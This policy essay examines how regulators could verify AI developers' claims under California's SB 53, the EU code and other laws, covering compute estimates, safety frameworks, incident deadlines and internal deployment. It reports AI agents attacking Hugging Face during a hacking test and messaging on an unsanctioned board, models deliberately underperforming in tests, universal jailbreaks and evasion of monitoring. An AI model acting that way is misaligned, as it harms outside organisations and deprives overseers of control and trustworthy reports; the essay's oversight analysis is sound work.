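A chatbot sometimes repeats an article because it has just retrieved it from the web, rather than because it was trained on it. This distinction matters in the Hungarian publisher Like Company's case against Google. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the EU's Court of Justice that "nothing supports the assumption" that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, but accepted that the Gemini chatbot had presumably used them to answer questions. His opinion doesn't bind the court, but it suggests that publishers will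 find it much easier to prove what a chatbot retrieved than what its developer trained it on.

### Showing that a list is complete

All these tests start with a text that somebody already suspects the developer of using. A planted string can show that the developer used a website missing from its published list of sources. But even if 100 such tests find nothing, the list may still be incomplete, because the developer may have used a source that nobody thought to test.

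An inspector with access to the stored data could draw 300 documents at random and trace each to a listed source. If she succeeds with all 300, she can be about 95 percent confident that unlisted sources make up less than 1 percent of the documents. But if the documents are of similar length, 1 percent of a 10-trillion-token dataset is 100 billion tokens, or about a million novels.

She would also have to know that the store holds everything the developer used. An employee could have deleted a folder the week before. She could learn this from download logs, backups, invoices from data vendors and interviews with engineers, but not from the model. If lawmakers want complete lists, they therefore have to give someone a right to inspect those records. Without that right, outsiders will probably catch only an occasional false statement about a source they know well.

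### Calculating training compute

Training compute looks much easier to check, because it depends on physical equipment:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training work. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. If a company runs 20,000 chips at 40 percent utilisation, and each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, together they perform 8 × 10^18 useful operations a second, or about 6.9 × 10^23 a day. The company passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations on day 15. After 90 days it has performed 6.2 × 10^25 operations, and it passes the American states' threshold of 10^26 on day 145.

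A regulator could confirm some of these figures without relying on the company's account.

| Input | Independent evidence | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of chips | Purchase and delivery records, cloud bills, a count in the data centre | Whether the company rented more elsewhere, and how many chips did other work |
| Peak speed | The manufacturer's specifications | The number format: many chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones |
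| Utilisation | Power readings give a rough indication | The actual figure, which requires the training logs |
| Time | Power readings and cloud bills show when the chips were busy | When this model's training began and ended |

A site's power supply is useful mainly as an upper limit on how much computing it can do. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the 20,000 chips draw about 28 megawatts, so a site with a 10-megawatt supply couldn't run them all at once. But power use doesn't show whether a busy 28-megawatt site is training one model, training five, or answering customers' questions.

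Outsiders have to estimate most of this, and their errors multiply. Suppose an analyst concludes from satellite images and press reports that the company used 15,000 to 25,000 chips for 70 to 110 days at 30 to 50 percent utilisation. The total could then be anywhere from 2.7 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The analyst can be fairly sure that the model is above the EU's threshold, but can't tell whether the American laws apply. *MÖVE* found that almost all companies document their computing and energy use poorly, so their documentation seldom helps.

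Even people with access to the logs may disagree about how much computing to count towards a model's training. SB 53 includes later training of the same model, but engineers might differ on whether to add the computing used to produce synthetic data or the computing used in a run that failed halfway. A regulator needs to publish counting rules before it can accuse anyone of reporting the wrong total.

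The regulator can use a second calculation to check the reported compute and data against each other. In ordinary language-model training, each token requires about six operations for every parameter used to process it. A model that uses all of its 400 billion parameters for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens would therefore need about 4.8 × 10^25 operations. If the hardware records show 6.2 × 10^25, the company has another 1.4 × 10^25 to explain. It may have trained the model further through trial and error, gone through some of the data twice, or used nearly 6 trillion tokens that it didn't report.

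The regulator could then ask a precise question about the gap, though the gap wouldn't identify a missing source. Broad size bands would ruin this check, because a company that reports only "more than 10 trillion tokens" could account for almost any gap.

### Compute as a guide to risk

A compute figure measures what a company put into a model, and only indirectly measures what the model can do. If the company in the example stops training on day 144, SB 53 doesn't cover its model, even though one more day of training would have made practically no difference to it. Better methods also let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models over time. OpenAI's o1-mini was already one such model in 2024.

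The content of the training data can matter more than the amount of computing. A fairly small model trained on specialist virology data might give more dangerous help than a much larger one trained on novels and websites. A developer can also teach a small model to imitate a large one, or improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each question. The compute threshold is still a reasonable way to decide whose models to examine first, because few companies can afford very large training runs, but the examination itself has to test what the models can do.

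### Proofs of training

Cryptographers and chip designers are working on ways for a developer to prove what it did without handing over its data or model. Most of these methods begin with a fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing one comma in the file produces a different fingerprint. If a developer gives a regulator the fingerprint of its dataset before training, it can't later present another dataset as the original. But the fingerprint doesn't show that the developer trained its model on that dataset, or that it used no other data.

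One way to show this is to repeat part of the training. The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and records which data it used between them. An inspector picks an interval at random, repeats the training and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If a run of 10^26 operations has 1,000 equal intervals, repeating one takes 10^23 operations, or about three days on 1,000 of the chips in the earlier example. If a developer hid extra data in 1 percent of the intervals, a single check would have a 99 percent chance of missing it, so the inspector would have to repeat many intervals.

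A deeper weakness of replaying is that a cheat can forge a record that passes. Chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so the inspector has to accept results that are close but not identical. Congyu Fang and colleagues demonstrated such forgeries in 2023 against proof-of-learning, the best-known version of the method. They concluded that nobody could make it provably secure without a better mathematical understanding of how training works.

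A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need for tolerance. It shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here it would show that a particular training program, run on the data with one fingerprint, produced the model with another. The regulator could check the proof in less than a second without seeing the data.

A proof of training is slow to produce. A system that Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented in 2024 needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a model with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and frontier models are many thousands of times larger.

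Secure hardware offers a faster way to check training. Some processors have a sealed area, known as a trusted execution environment, that runs a program in isolation and issues a signed statement of which program it ran. A developer could train a model inside such an area and show the regulator the statement. But the regulator would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the developer would have physical access to the machine.

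Someone with physical possession of a server may be able to forge such statements. In October 2025 academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory to extract the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to sign them. Seals, cameras and surprise visits would make this harder, but verification would then depend on inspections again, rather than on technical proof alone.

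Shen and colleagues list cryptographic proofs and secure hardware as directions for research, and as of 2026 neither can give a regulator dependable proof of how a company trained a frontier model. Some difficulties would remain even with better technology. Changing one comma in a copy of the novelist's book gives the file an unrelated fingerprint, so proving that the training data exclude her exact file does little to show that they exclude her book. A proof also covers only the training run that the developer chose to submit.

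Legislators could still require developers to register dataset fingerprints before training and to keep logs and some checkpoints for several years. A checkpoint for a model with 400 billion parameters is several terabytes, so storing hundreds would be expensive, though it would cost very little compared with training. Two years later, an inspector could examine those records with whatever methods exist by then, but couldn't recreate them if the company had deleted them.

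## Checking safety plans and model reports

Outsiders have little to compare a training-data summary with, but they can compare a developer's safety framework with the report it publishes for each new model, and they need no special access to do so. The developer sets out in the framework what it will do if a model proves dangerous, then describes in the report what it did. Such a comparison led to the first public accusation under California's SB 53.

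### What SB 53 makes large developers write

SB 53's rules for both documents are in California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12. A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that covers ten topics. The topics include how it sets the thresholds at which a capability could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about the risks it finds, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages risks from using models internally. The developer must describe its approach to each topic, but the law sets no minimum for any of them. For example, a company could probably cover the topic of outside assessors by writing that it consults them "where appropriate".

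The developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change.

The model report must come out no later than the model. In it, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. Those other steps should be the most useful information for checking the company's promises, since they connect the framework with what the company did.

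But a summary can omit a great deal, and the duty to explain redactions doesn't cover those omissions, because a company that summarises an internal document hasn't redacted anything. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for example, publicly summarises an internal report on cybersecurity safeguards, which contains further details that OpenAI considers unsuitable for publication. OpenAI may well be right to withhold them, since attackers could use some of them, but readers can't tell whether it also left out an embarrassing result.

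SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. The exception for honest mistakes requires both good faith and reasonableness. Suppose a company reports that it monitored all internal use of a model, but one research team had switched the monitoring off. If the report's author relied on a log that wrongly showed full coverage, the exception may apply. If she just assumed that every team was complying, she acted in good faith but probably not reasonably. A California Assembly committee analysis lists this exception among the changes that narrowed the bill.

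The exception applies only to statements. This section of the code makes no such exception to the duty to comply with the framework, so a company that sincerely misunderstands its own promise may still break the law by failing to keep it.

### The EU code's safety chapter

The safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models calls for the same two documents, mainly for the AI Office to read. It covers the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation of people. Developers that sign must also decide how much risk is acceptable and justify releasing a model on that basis. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they set their thresholds, but not why the remaining risk is acceptable.

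OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its EU framework. In it, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might undermine that reasoning. If the reasoning depended on a model being unable to evade monitoring, for example, an official could use this record to reconsider whether the risks were acceptable as soon as a test showed that the model could evade it.

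However, the public version gives no figure for acceptable risk, and OpenAI relies partly on "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI sets no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach to that risk exploratory. The EU code therefore makes companies consider more risks and explain more of their reasoning, but they still set most of the standards themselves.

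### Comparing a framework with a model report

A reader can check a framework against a report in four steps.

1. **List the promises.** Note every commitment to do something, and split sentences that contain two.
2. **Sort them.** A promise is testable if someone with the company's records could establish whether it applied and whether the company kept it. "We will run this test before every release" is testable, but "we will apply appropriate safeguards" isn't.
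3. **Find the matching evidence in the report.** A test result or a named assessor is better evidence than a statement that the company complied.
4. **Note what is missing, and any reason the company gives.** A gap is a question for the company and doesn't prove that it broke a promise.

The table below applies these steps to the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, and to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safety plan it used to assess the model. The framework tracks three areas of danger: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It has two danger levels, High and Critical, and OpenAI treated the model as High in the first two areas. Nine of the ten promises come from the framework's opening sections, and the tenth, to publish findings, comes from OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.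 "Misalignment" means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

| Promise | Testable? | Evidence in the system card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure the model's abilities in all three areas | Yes | Results from nine in-house evaluations |
| Publish the findings with each frontier release | Yes | The card itself |
| Have the internal Safety Advisory Group advise on safeguards | Yes | A statement that the group found the cyber safeguards sufficient |
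| Require a report on misalignment safeguards for High models | Yes, if taken literally | None for internal use |
| Allow for models that deliberately underperform in tests | Yes | An outside tester found some underperformance; OpenAI counted refusals as successes but described no allowance for deliberately wrong answers |
| Protect the model with High-standard security | No | A general description, without test results |
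| Apply High-standard safeguards against biological misuse | No | A statement that the existing safeguards still apply |
| Apply High-standard safeguards against cyber misuse | No | Error rates, 3,526 hours of attack testing and a British government test |
| Apply High-standard safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal use | No | Monitoring that OpenAI itself considers inadequate for this purpose |
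| Contribute to better cyber defence | No | Named programmes, including a free security tool for some open-source projects |

Five of the ten promises are testable. The card gives specific evidence for four, gives only a statement or general description for three, and leaves a gap on the other three. Another reader might sort some of them differently. The promises about a misalignment report and deliberate underperformance come from a list of "potential" responses, so OpenAI could say it never firmly committed to them.

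The promise on cyber misuse has the most evidence but no clear pass mark. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard that the online post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls "super vague". According to the card, hired testers found six universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably get past a safeguard. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI disclosed all this and still judged the risk sufficiently minimised, partly because it expected to detect and ban people who used jailbreaks. If it had promised that no expert would find a universal jailbreak within 100 hours, the UK institute's result would have shown that the safeguard had failed, but under the actual wording it's hard to say what result would show that.

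### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's promise about misalignment in internal use led to the first public dispute over compliance with SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without misalignment safeguards that its framework required. The framework's wording is narrower than this suggests. For models with High cyber capability, OpenAI promised to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", which means use by OpenAI's own staff.

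The Midas Project interprets this as covering every model that OpenAI treats as High in cybersecurity. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

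Both readings have some support in the framework, which lists risks and safeguards in separate columns of a table. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the risk column, where OpenAI explains that a highly autonomous model might get around its monitoring. The safeguard column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which could mean that each safeguard applies only where its risk exists. But the entry for misalignment safeguards doesn't mention autonomy, and neither do the entries around it, which apply to every High model.

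*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is useful evidence because it predates the dispute by ten months. The post interprets the promise as the Midas Project does, but adds "probably". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who read the documents after the accusation, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It told Nolan that the model had not shown this ability in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed. In the card, OpenAI admits it has no robust test for long-range autonomy. The card's other evidence is mixed. The model succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, and American government testers saw it still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of multi-stage attacks.

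OpenAI was also more cautious about cybersecurity than about autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out. It couldn't reliably test for autonomy either, but there it relied on the absence of evidence. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

The Attorney General would face a further difficulty, because OpenAI names the *Frontier Governance Framework*, not the *Preparedness Framework*, as its SB 53 framework. If that was already the case in February 2026, OpenAI could argue that SB 53 didn't oblige it to keep this promise. But OpenAI didn't make that argument in its reported reply, and it says the two documents together set out its practices. The ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk also covers statements outside the official framework.

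The note in the system card would help OpenAI show good faith, since the company disclosed its interpretation when it released the model. The Attorney General could still ask whether the note clarified the framework or materially changed it. A material change would have required OpenAI to publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating, and no official finding has become public since. Nobody yet knows how California will interpret an ambiguous safety promise. Legislators could settle this by making the stricter reasonable reading apply until the company publishes a revised framework. That would also give companies a reason to write clearly.

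The Midas Project has since made a simpler accusation against SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. The group argued that SpaceXAI may have broken California law by failing to publish transparency documents, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. It is much easier to show that a document is missing than that a company broke a promise, provided that the law covers the model.

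### Standards that companies can rewrite

A company can also delete a commitment instead of relying on ambiguous wording. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's comparison of companies, urges Anthropic to reverse the change and replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. It also credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and a commitment to third-party audits.

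A reasonable argument for dropping the pledge is that a company that pauses alone may give the lead to a less careful rival, and the world may be no safer. But the change also makes Anthropic's conduct harder to check. An inspector testing the old pledge had to know whether the safeguards were adequate and whether work had stopped. Now she would also have to know how far ahead of its competitors Anthropic was, and much of the evidence for that is confidential and held by several companies.

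SB 53 lets developers make changes like this if they publish and justify them within 30 days of making them. The public could therefore rely for up to a month on a promise that the company has already dropped.

One of the clearer promises in the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework is that if a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might have reached that level. The same day, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

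OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, two days before the model's rollout began. OpenAI had paused one type of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, but it hadn't stopped all development. To judge whether OpenAI broke its promise, an inspector would need to find out when it had enough evidence to rate Astra as Critical, when it finished specifying the safeguards, and what work continued in between. The company's announcements aren't enough, because they show only when it told the public.

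Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) reached the conclusion in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, by examining which actions the framework requires and which it only encourages or allows. For example, it allows OpenAI's leadership to reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

The best reply to such criticism is that a promise a company writes for itself is still useful if it is public and binding. Without the old text, nobody could have shown that Anthropic had weakened its policy. Employees, customers and legislators can also compare one company's promises with another's. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can sue a company that leaves a strict promise on its website while secretly ignoring it. A company that wants to abandon a promise has to do so in public and explain why.

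This works only for promises specific enough to break. The law's ban on false statements may also discourage companies from talking about catastrophic risk, as a reader points out in a comment on the online post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Large developers must still summarise their assessments of that risk in model reports, but they can say less about it in interviews and blog posts.

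California could still ask for more precise promises. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices the state faces as it implements SB 53. For each important promise, the state could ask companies to specify what result triggers it, what they will do in response, by when, and what evidence they will publish. Companies would still choose the thresholds, but outsiders could tell when a model had crossed one.

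### Comparing disclosure across companies

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which compares how much companies disclose. The latest edition, from December 2025, awards one point for each of 100 items of information that a company discloses about how it built its flagship model, what the model can do and how people use it. Seven of the thirteen companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*.

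Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) gives the average transparency score as 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 recorded in 2023. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new questions and companies, including xAI and DeepSeek.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave IBM the highest score, 95, and xAI and Midjourney the lowest, 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or their efforts to reduce those risks. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored, on average, about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing how they built their models, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. This may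 be because business customers are more likely to demand such information before they buy.

The index is a good guide to how much information companies disclose. It doesn't test whether that information is true, and a high score doesn't mean that a model is safe. IBM could earn a point for describing a serious risk even if it had done nothing about it.

The index also can't show whether SB 53 is working, because the models it scored, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, came out before the law took effect in January 2026. It does provide a baseline, and if the law is working, the next edition should show large developers disclosing more about severe risks and how they manage them. All thirteen companies disclosed little or nothing about environmental impact, and there is less reason to expect that to improve because SB 53 doesn't cover it.

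## Incident reports, internal use and whistleblowers

Anyone can compare a safety framework with a model report, because the developer publishes both. But a model can do damage during a test, or while employees use it months before its release, and outsiders may not hear about it. Transparency rules are meant to cover such cases in three ways. Developers must report serious incidents to an authority, large developers must send the American states confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and most of the laws protect employees who report what a company has left out.

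### Deadlines for reporting an incident

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority that can respond, such as the police. The other laws set different deadlines and count them from different starting points.

| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts | Who receives the report |
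| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe it | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, from 2027 | 72 hours | When the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General |
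| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | When the developer learns that its model was involved | The AI Office |

New York and Illinois also have the 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Their wording makes it harder for a company to delay by saying it is still investigating, since a reasonable belief is enough to start the reporting period.

California's incident reports go through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Members of the public can use it too, so a company whose systems a model has attacked could file a report. The office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

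### The incidents of 2026

The best-known incidents of 2026 involved other organisations' computer systems. In July, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that OpenAI later found its agents had also interacted unexpectedly with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Census Bureau. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. A malicious software package from one of those models ran on 15 systems.

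In the table, a dash marks missing information.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When those affected knew | When it became public | Who found it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | By July 16 | July 16; detailed reports on August 26 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI traced it to its own agents |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | – | September 10, when the government was told | – | – |
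| SEC and Census Bureau websites | Summer | During a later review | – | Late September | OpenAI |
| Breaches by Anthropic's models | From April | – | – | July 30 | Announced by Anthropic |

Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI established that its own agents were responsible. In the Medicare case, 84 days passed before the Australian government knew. A delay like that can include both the time a developer takes to notice what its model did and the time it then takes to tell anyone, and a reporting deadline shortens only the second.

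If a developer's model attacks an organisation, SB 53 also doesn't require the developer to tell that organisation, though other laws, such as data breach laws, may require it. OpenAI told CBS News that it had notified the affected organisations.

### Whether SB 53 required a report on Hugging Face

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a critical safety incident in four clauses, and an event qualifies if it fits any one of them.

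1. **Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.** Nothing reported about the attack suggests that anyone was hurt, so this clause doesn't apply, whatever the agents took.
2. **A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.** A cyberattack without human oversight is the right kind of event. But nobody has reported harm anywhere near the act's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count.
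3. **The developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or is injured.** OpenAI evidently lost control of its agents, but this clause also requires an injury.
4. **A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.** This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

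Only the fourth clause could have required a report. Its exception for tests probably doesn't exempt OpenAI, because a test of hacking ability isn't designed to make a model deceive its developer. The increase in risk is also fairly easy to argue, since METR, a research group that investigated the attack, found that about 700 agents took part.

It is harder to say whether the agents deceived OpenAI. An agent that gets around a control by finding an open route out of its test environment hasn't deceived its developer unless it also does something like falsify a log or disguise its messages. METR found that agents supposedly isolated from each other had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. This was deception only if they tried to hide it.

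SB 53 therefore required a report only if the agents had concealed something from OpenAI. A cautious company would have filed one anyway, but a lawyer could in good faith have advised that it didn't have to. If OpenAI had enough evidence on July 20, any required report was due by August 4. The public can't use a records request to find out whether OpenAI filed one, because California exempts these reports from its public records law.

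New York's original definition was much broader. It covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* gives the example of a model acting "other than at the request of a user", and National Law Review also lists the critical failure of technical controls. The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly have qualified. But New York later amended the act to use California's definition, so the attack would raise the same doubt about deception in both New York and Illinois.

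The EU code would probably have required a report. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that the code covers serious cybersecurity breaches at any stage of a model's life, even if the developer never releases the model.

A reasonable argument for a narrow definition is that agents constantly do small things nobody asked for, such as deleting the wrong file, and a regulator flooded with such reports could miss the serious ones. But legislators could add a clause on models that gain unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, whether or not anyone is hurt. That would cover the Hugging Face incident but not the deleted file, and nobody would need to decide whether the model had been deceptive.

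### A deadline that rewards not looking

California gives a company 15 days to report an incident after finding it, so a company that rarely or never checks its logs can report months later, or not at all, without missing the deadline. Suppose three companies each have a reportable incident on March 1. The first checks its agents' logs every night, finds the incident on March 2 and must report it by March 17. The second checks its logs once a quarter, finds the incident on May 30 and has until June 14. The third deletes its logs after 30 days without reading them, so it never finds the incident and never has to report it.

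The first company has made the most effort but will have the most incidents on file with the state, while the third has saved the cost of monitoring and has none on file.

New York's and Illinois's wording wouldn't change this much. The second company would have to report by June 2, but the third would still never learn the facts that start the clock. A shorter deadline also puts more pressure on the first company, which would have three days to work out what happened. (It could correct its report later, since all three states allow amended reports.)

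Companies have other reasons to look for incidents. A victim may find one first, as Hugging Face did, and it is embarrassing for a company to learn from someone else what its own model has been doing. SB 53 also requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it identifies critical safety incidents. A developer that promises to check its logs every night must do so, but the act sets no minimum frequency.

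A better rule would require developers to keep the logs of agents that can reach the internet and to review them within, say, seven days. The 15-day clock would start when the developer found the incident or when the review was due, whichever came first. In the example, the second and third companies would have to report by March 23. If they hadn't reviewed their logs by then, they would be in breach, and an inspector could show this from the missing review without proving what anyone knew.

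Regulators could also ask when the company discovered the incident. California's form must include fields for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. A report filed 84 days after an incident would therefore show a long delay, but not whether the company was slow to notice the incident or slow to report it.

### Why rules triggered by release miss internal use

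The state laws require a developer to publish a report on a model by the time it makes the model available to a third party for use, which the laws define as deployment. A company could therefore use a new model internally for a year, to write code and help train the next model, without publishing a report on it.

Internal use can be riskier than public use. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often give their own staff models that comply with any request, because the usual refusals get in the way of research. Internal models may also have access to confidential code and permission to start training runs, which a customer's chatbot lacks. If a public chatbot misbehaves, users may complain and journalists may write about it, but outsiders have no such way of noticing a problem with an internal model.

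Companies release public models in versions, so each release is an obvious time for an assessment, but an internal model may change every day. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then keeps training and connecting to new tools throughout February. By March it may be able to do much more, even though no single change counted as material under the company's own criteria.

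California's main rule on internal use requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from that use, by default every three months. Legislators made these assessments confidential late in the bill's passage, according to a California Legislature analysis. The word "any" also weakens the duty, because a company that did no assessment in a quarter could say it had nothing to summarise. A company's framework must describe how it assesses risk from internal use, but the company decides how often to do so. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively" internally. The act doesn't define that word, which could mean 3,000 employees using a model occasionally or 20 researchers running it day and night.

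A California developer can choose a different reasonable schedule for its summaries by notifying the state's emergency office, whereas in New York and Illinois the authority has to agree. New York's office may pass the summaries to other government bodies. California's act expressly allows this only for incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, so it is unclear whether officials in the emergency office may show the Attorney General a summary that alarms them.

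The EU also ties its more detailed model reports to placing a model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that if a model stays inside the company, the AI Office would mainly see the developer's general safety framework and any incident reports. They argue that the AI Act probably covers most models in internal use, because a company usually has to build a model into a larger system before its staff can use it. Nobody has tested this reading in court.

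### What companies could disclose about internal use

None of these rules specifies what a summary should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of contents for any model that a company uses for work that shapes its own research or systems, such as writing training code or generating training data. This includes models that the public can also use.

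| Category | Examples of what companies would disclose | Main benefit | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research skill; the share of internal computing spent running them | Outsiders can see a jump in ability before release | Rivals learn about unreleased models and may speed up their own work |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction; how many changes to the training system a human expert reviews | Outsiders can judge how far an error or sabotage might spread | Rivals learn the company's methods, and the company may attract bad publicity |
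| Safety measures | How the company monitors models; whether it has tried to defeat its own monitoring; results of misalignment tests | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers, or the models themselves, could learn how to evade the monitoring |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; how staff raise concerns; how often the company reviews its rules | Outsiders can see whether insiders could misuse a model and whether warnings have somewhere to go | Companies may avoid examining themselves closely, or point to a rival with weaker rules |

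Charnock and colleagues propose that companies deal with most of these risks by publishing general summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outside experts. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. Some already disclose part of this voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, said it allowed 24 hours to test its Mythos Preview model for misalignment before using it widely inside the company.

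Expert scrutiny has proved useful in practice. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But he had the company's cooperation, and a published summary would have given him much less to work with.

The proposal prioritises four items: which worrying behaviours a company monitors and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, what safeguards it has, and what share of changes to its training system a human expert reviews. The last is the most useful because regulators can track the number over time. If a company makes 2,000 changes a month and experts review 95 percent of them, 100 go in unreviewed. If the review rate fell to 80 percent, 400 would.

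Such a figure is also easy to inflate, because a ten-second glance at a change counts as a review. This is presumably why Charnock and colleagues also ask how changes are reviewed. A company could go further by planting faulty changes and reporting how many its reviewers caught.

The list might still have missed the Hugging Face attack. It covers models that do work for the company, but those agents were taking a test, and it isn't obvious that testing a model counts as using it. SB 53 doesn't define internal use either. Regulators should state that tests count as internal use whenever a model has tools that could affect systems outside the company.

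Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports, but think developers have little incentive to mislead, because their published frameworks leave a written record. That seems too optimistic, because a written record exposes a false report only if someone later finds out what happened. Outside testing can help. In early 2026, for example, four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR examine the strongest models they were using internally. But employees are often the best source on what happens on an ordinary working day.

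### What whistleblowers can add

A document contains only what its author decided to write down. An employee may know what was left out, for example that her team skipped a test, that a manager omitted a bad result from a summary, or that nobody read the logs. She can also tell an investigator which records exist, so that he can ask for the right ones.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter, which AGORA reproduces in full, forbids developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee is protected even if the report turns out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe it.

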